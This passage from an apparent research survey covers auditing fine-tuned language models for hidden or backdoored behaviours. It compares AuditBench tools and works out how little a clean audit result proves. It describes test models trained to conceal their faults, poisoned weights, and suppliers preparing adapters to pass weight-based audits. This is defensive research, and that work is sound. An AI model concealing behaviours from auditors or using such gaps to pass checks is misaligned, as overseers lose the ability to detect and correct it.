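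*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method, trained without labelled explanations, for putting activations into words. Agents using it beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark, but that benchmark was built around a single deliberately misaligned model.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

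The success rates in this and earlier sections come from quite different procedures.

| Tool | What it needs from the base model | What produces the answer | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench's black-box tools | Nothing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One right guess in ten |
| Introspection adapter | Hundreds of fine-tunes of it with known behaviours | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One right guess in ten |
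| SVD rank truncation | Its weights | GPT-5 | One right guess in ten |
| Activation Difference Lens | Its activations | GPT-5 | A grade from 1 to 5, on other test models |
| LoRAcles (development versions) | Its weights and thousands of fine-tunes | The describer itself | One right answer in six |

A tool that subtracts the base weights uses information that AuditBench's own tools did not have, so a higher score may reflect better access rather than a better method. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes another method besides truncation, adversarial decoding, which partly avoids this problem. It compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and a reference model assign to each possible next token, and amplifies the differences. This can bring out words that the fine-tuned model would almost never produce in normal use. The method performed as well as truncation,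 and it still worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the base model.

The score also depends on the choice of investigator and measure. Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle's yes-or-no answers about sycophancy were only 50% accurate because it answered "no" too often. But the probabilities behind those answers gave an AUROC of 0.83.

Allowing ten guesses is also generous when each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. An investigator that ignored the target and always guessed common faults, including flattery, agreeing with false statements, self-promotion, emotional manipulation and invented citations, would correctly identify 5 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, or 36%, if the grader accepted the wording. The real investigator scored about the same with chat alone. Its successes came from actual conversations, but its score should be compared with this guessing baseline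 rather than with zero.

The benchmark itself has changed. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that many KTO-trained models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message as the target. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

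Shenoy and colleagues reported that introspection adapters reached 59%, well ahead of the next-best tool, but scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results. The adapters' lead might disappear if someone tested both tools on the same version of the models.

### Are test models easier to read than ordinary fine-tunes?

Tools that pick up traces of the training data probably work better on narrowly fine-tuned models. Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and mixing ordinary text into the training removes much of that shift (see the section on tracing). The AuditBench results fit this pattern, since its document-trained models are easier to audit than the others, whose training included ordinary conversations. But the documents also describe the behaviour explicitly, which may be part of the reason.

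An ordinary fine-tune may also change many things, such as a model's tone, the length of its answers and what it refuses, and an auditor would have to decide which changes matter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that narrowly fine-tuned test models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat assistants.

The test models may be harder to audit by direct questioning than a model that picked up a fault by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, after KTO concealment training, the test models confessed on only about 1–2% of prompts. A model with an accidental fault has had no such training.

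Test models also have unintended faults. Even after the correction, some AuditBench models gave made-up facts about themselves, such as their number of parameters, or went off topic. They may also have kept quirks from the original Llama model. An investigator that reports one of these faults gets no credit, even though the fault is real.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool with a 59% success rate on AuditBench would find 59% of the hidden behaviours in strangers' adapters. The figure still helps estimate roughly how much a clean result could mean.

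### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 5% of the adapters from some source have a hidden behaviour. An auditor investigates each one with an introspection adapter and passes it if nothing turns up. A success rate of 59% means a miss rate of 41%. AuditBench has no clean models, so nobody knows what share of them would pass, but assume 80%. For 10,000 adapters, the results would be:

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
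|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | 205 | 295 | 500 |
| Clean | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |

Of the 7,805 adapters that pass, 205 have a hidden behaviour. The chance for any one of them is

(0.05 × 0.41) / (0.05 × 0.41 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6%. The pass has roughly halved the risk, so an auditor who couldn't accept a 5% risk will probably not be satisfied.

In mass screening, false alarms were the main difficulty, but here they hardly matter. If every clean adapter passed, the chance after a pass would still be 2.1%. The miss rate has a much larger effect:

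| Miss rate | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 41% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the tool passes 80% of adapters whether or not they hide something, so a pass provides no information. A tool can be this uninformative about a particular behaviour even if its average performance is good. For example, the AuditBench investigator reliably found flattery through chat alone but never found the bias against AI regulation in the version described above. A clean result from it would be decent evidence that a model doesn't flatter its users, but almost no evidence about whether the model is biased against AI regulation.

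The 41% is also optimistic, since it allows ten guesses per attempt. The risk remaining after a pass also depends on the starting estimate. With the same error rates, a pass lowers a 1% risk to 0.5% and a 20% risk to 11%, so an audit report should state that estimate.

All these figures apply only if nobody prepared the adapter to pass the audit. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) reports that weight-based auditors can fail when an adversarial supplier controls the weights they are given.

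### Several clean results together

Multiplying the miss rates of two tools is valid only if the tools make their mistakes independently. If a second tool with the same error rates did so, it would miss 41% of the 205 adapters with hidden behaviours that the first tool missed, or 84. It would pass 6,080 of the 7,600 remaining clean adapters. An adapter that passed both tools would then have an 84/6,164 chance of a hidden behaviour, or about 1.4%.

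Now suppose that 160 of the 500 hidden behaviours need a rare trigger that neither tool can find. Each tool also misses 45 of the other 340, so its overall miss rate is still 41%. If the tools' mistakes on those 340 are independent, both tools miss only about 6 of them. They also both miss the 160 with rare triggers, so 166 adapters with hidden behaviours pass twice. If false alarms are still independent, the chance that an adapter passing twice has a hidden behaviour is 166/6,246, or 2.7%, which is no lower than after one pass.

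Auditing tools often share blind spots. AuditBench's SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools all examined activations from the same 50 prompts, so all three will miss a behaviour if none of those prompts brings out any sign of it. On the hardest models, no tool added much beyond what chat revealed, which also suggests that the tools tend to fail on the same targets.

Petri and ordinary chat make a better pair, because they had similar success rates but found different behaviours. The investigator relied too heavily on Petri when it had both, so an auditor may do better to run a separate investigation with each tool and combine the findings. Quantifying how much evidence several clean results provide would first require measuring how often the tools miss the same models.

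### What each kind of evidence supports

Records can cover the training run as well as the finished file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records hashes of a model's parameters at set points during fine-tuning, so that a checker can recompute the steps between them. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to allow for small mismatches. The changes needed to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than these mismatches, which makes that kind of tampering detectable. But if the backdoor was in the agreed training data, the recomputed steps would still match the records.

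In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models read the weights of small language models as plain text and had to find the poisoned one without running any code. OpenAI's Astra flagged a model poisoned throughout its training in all 10 runs, but it flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. The auditing models could often identify the poisoned model, but not what it had learned to do.

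Behavioural tests are the most direct evidence, because they show the model's replies. The base model should be tested on the same prompts as the fine-tuned model, since it may have the same fault. If 300 varied prompts produce no sign of a behaviour, its true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms. That limit does not apply to prompts containing a trigger that nobody tried.

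| Evidence | Statement it supports | Statement it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Records, such as signatures, hashes and training logs | This is the file the publisher signed, or the result of the recorded training run. | The training data were harmless, or the model behaves well. |
| Weight statistics | This adapter resembles tampered ones and deserves a closer look. | It has a backdoor, or an adapter with a low score is clean. |
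| Directions in weights or activations | Fine-tuning changed how the model responds to this kind of input, or moved it towards this subject. | This is everything that changed, or the change is harmful. |
| Descriptions from a trained describer or oracle | The model may have this behaviour, which the auditor can now test. | The model has this behaviour, or has no others. |
| Behavioural tests | On these prompts, the fine-tuned model did this and the base model did not. | The model behaves the same way on prompts that nobody tried. |
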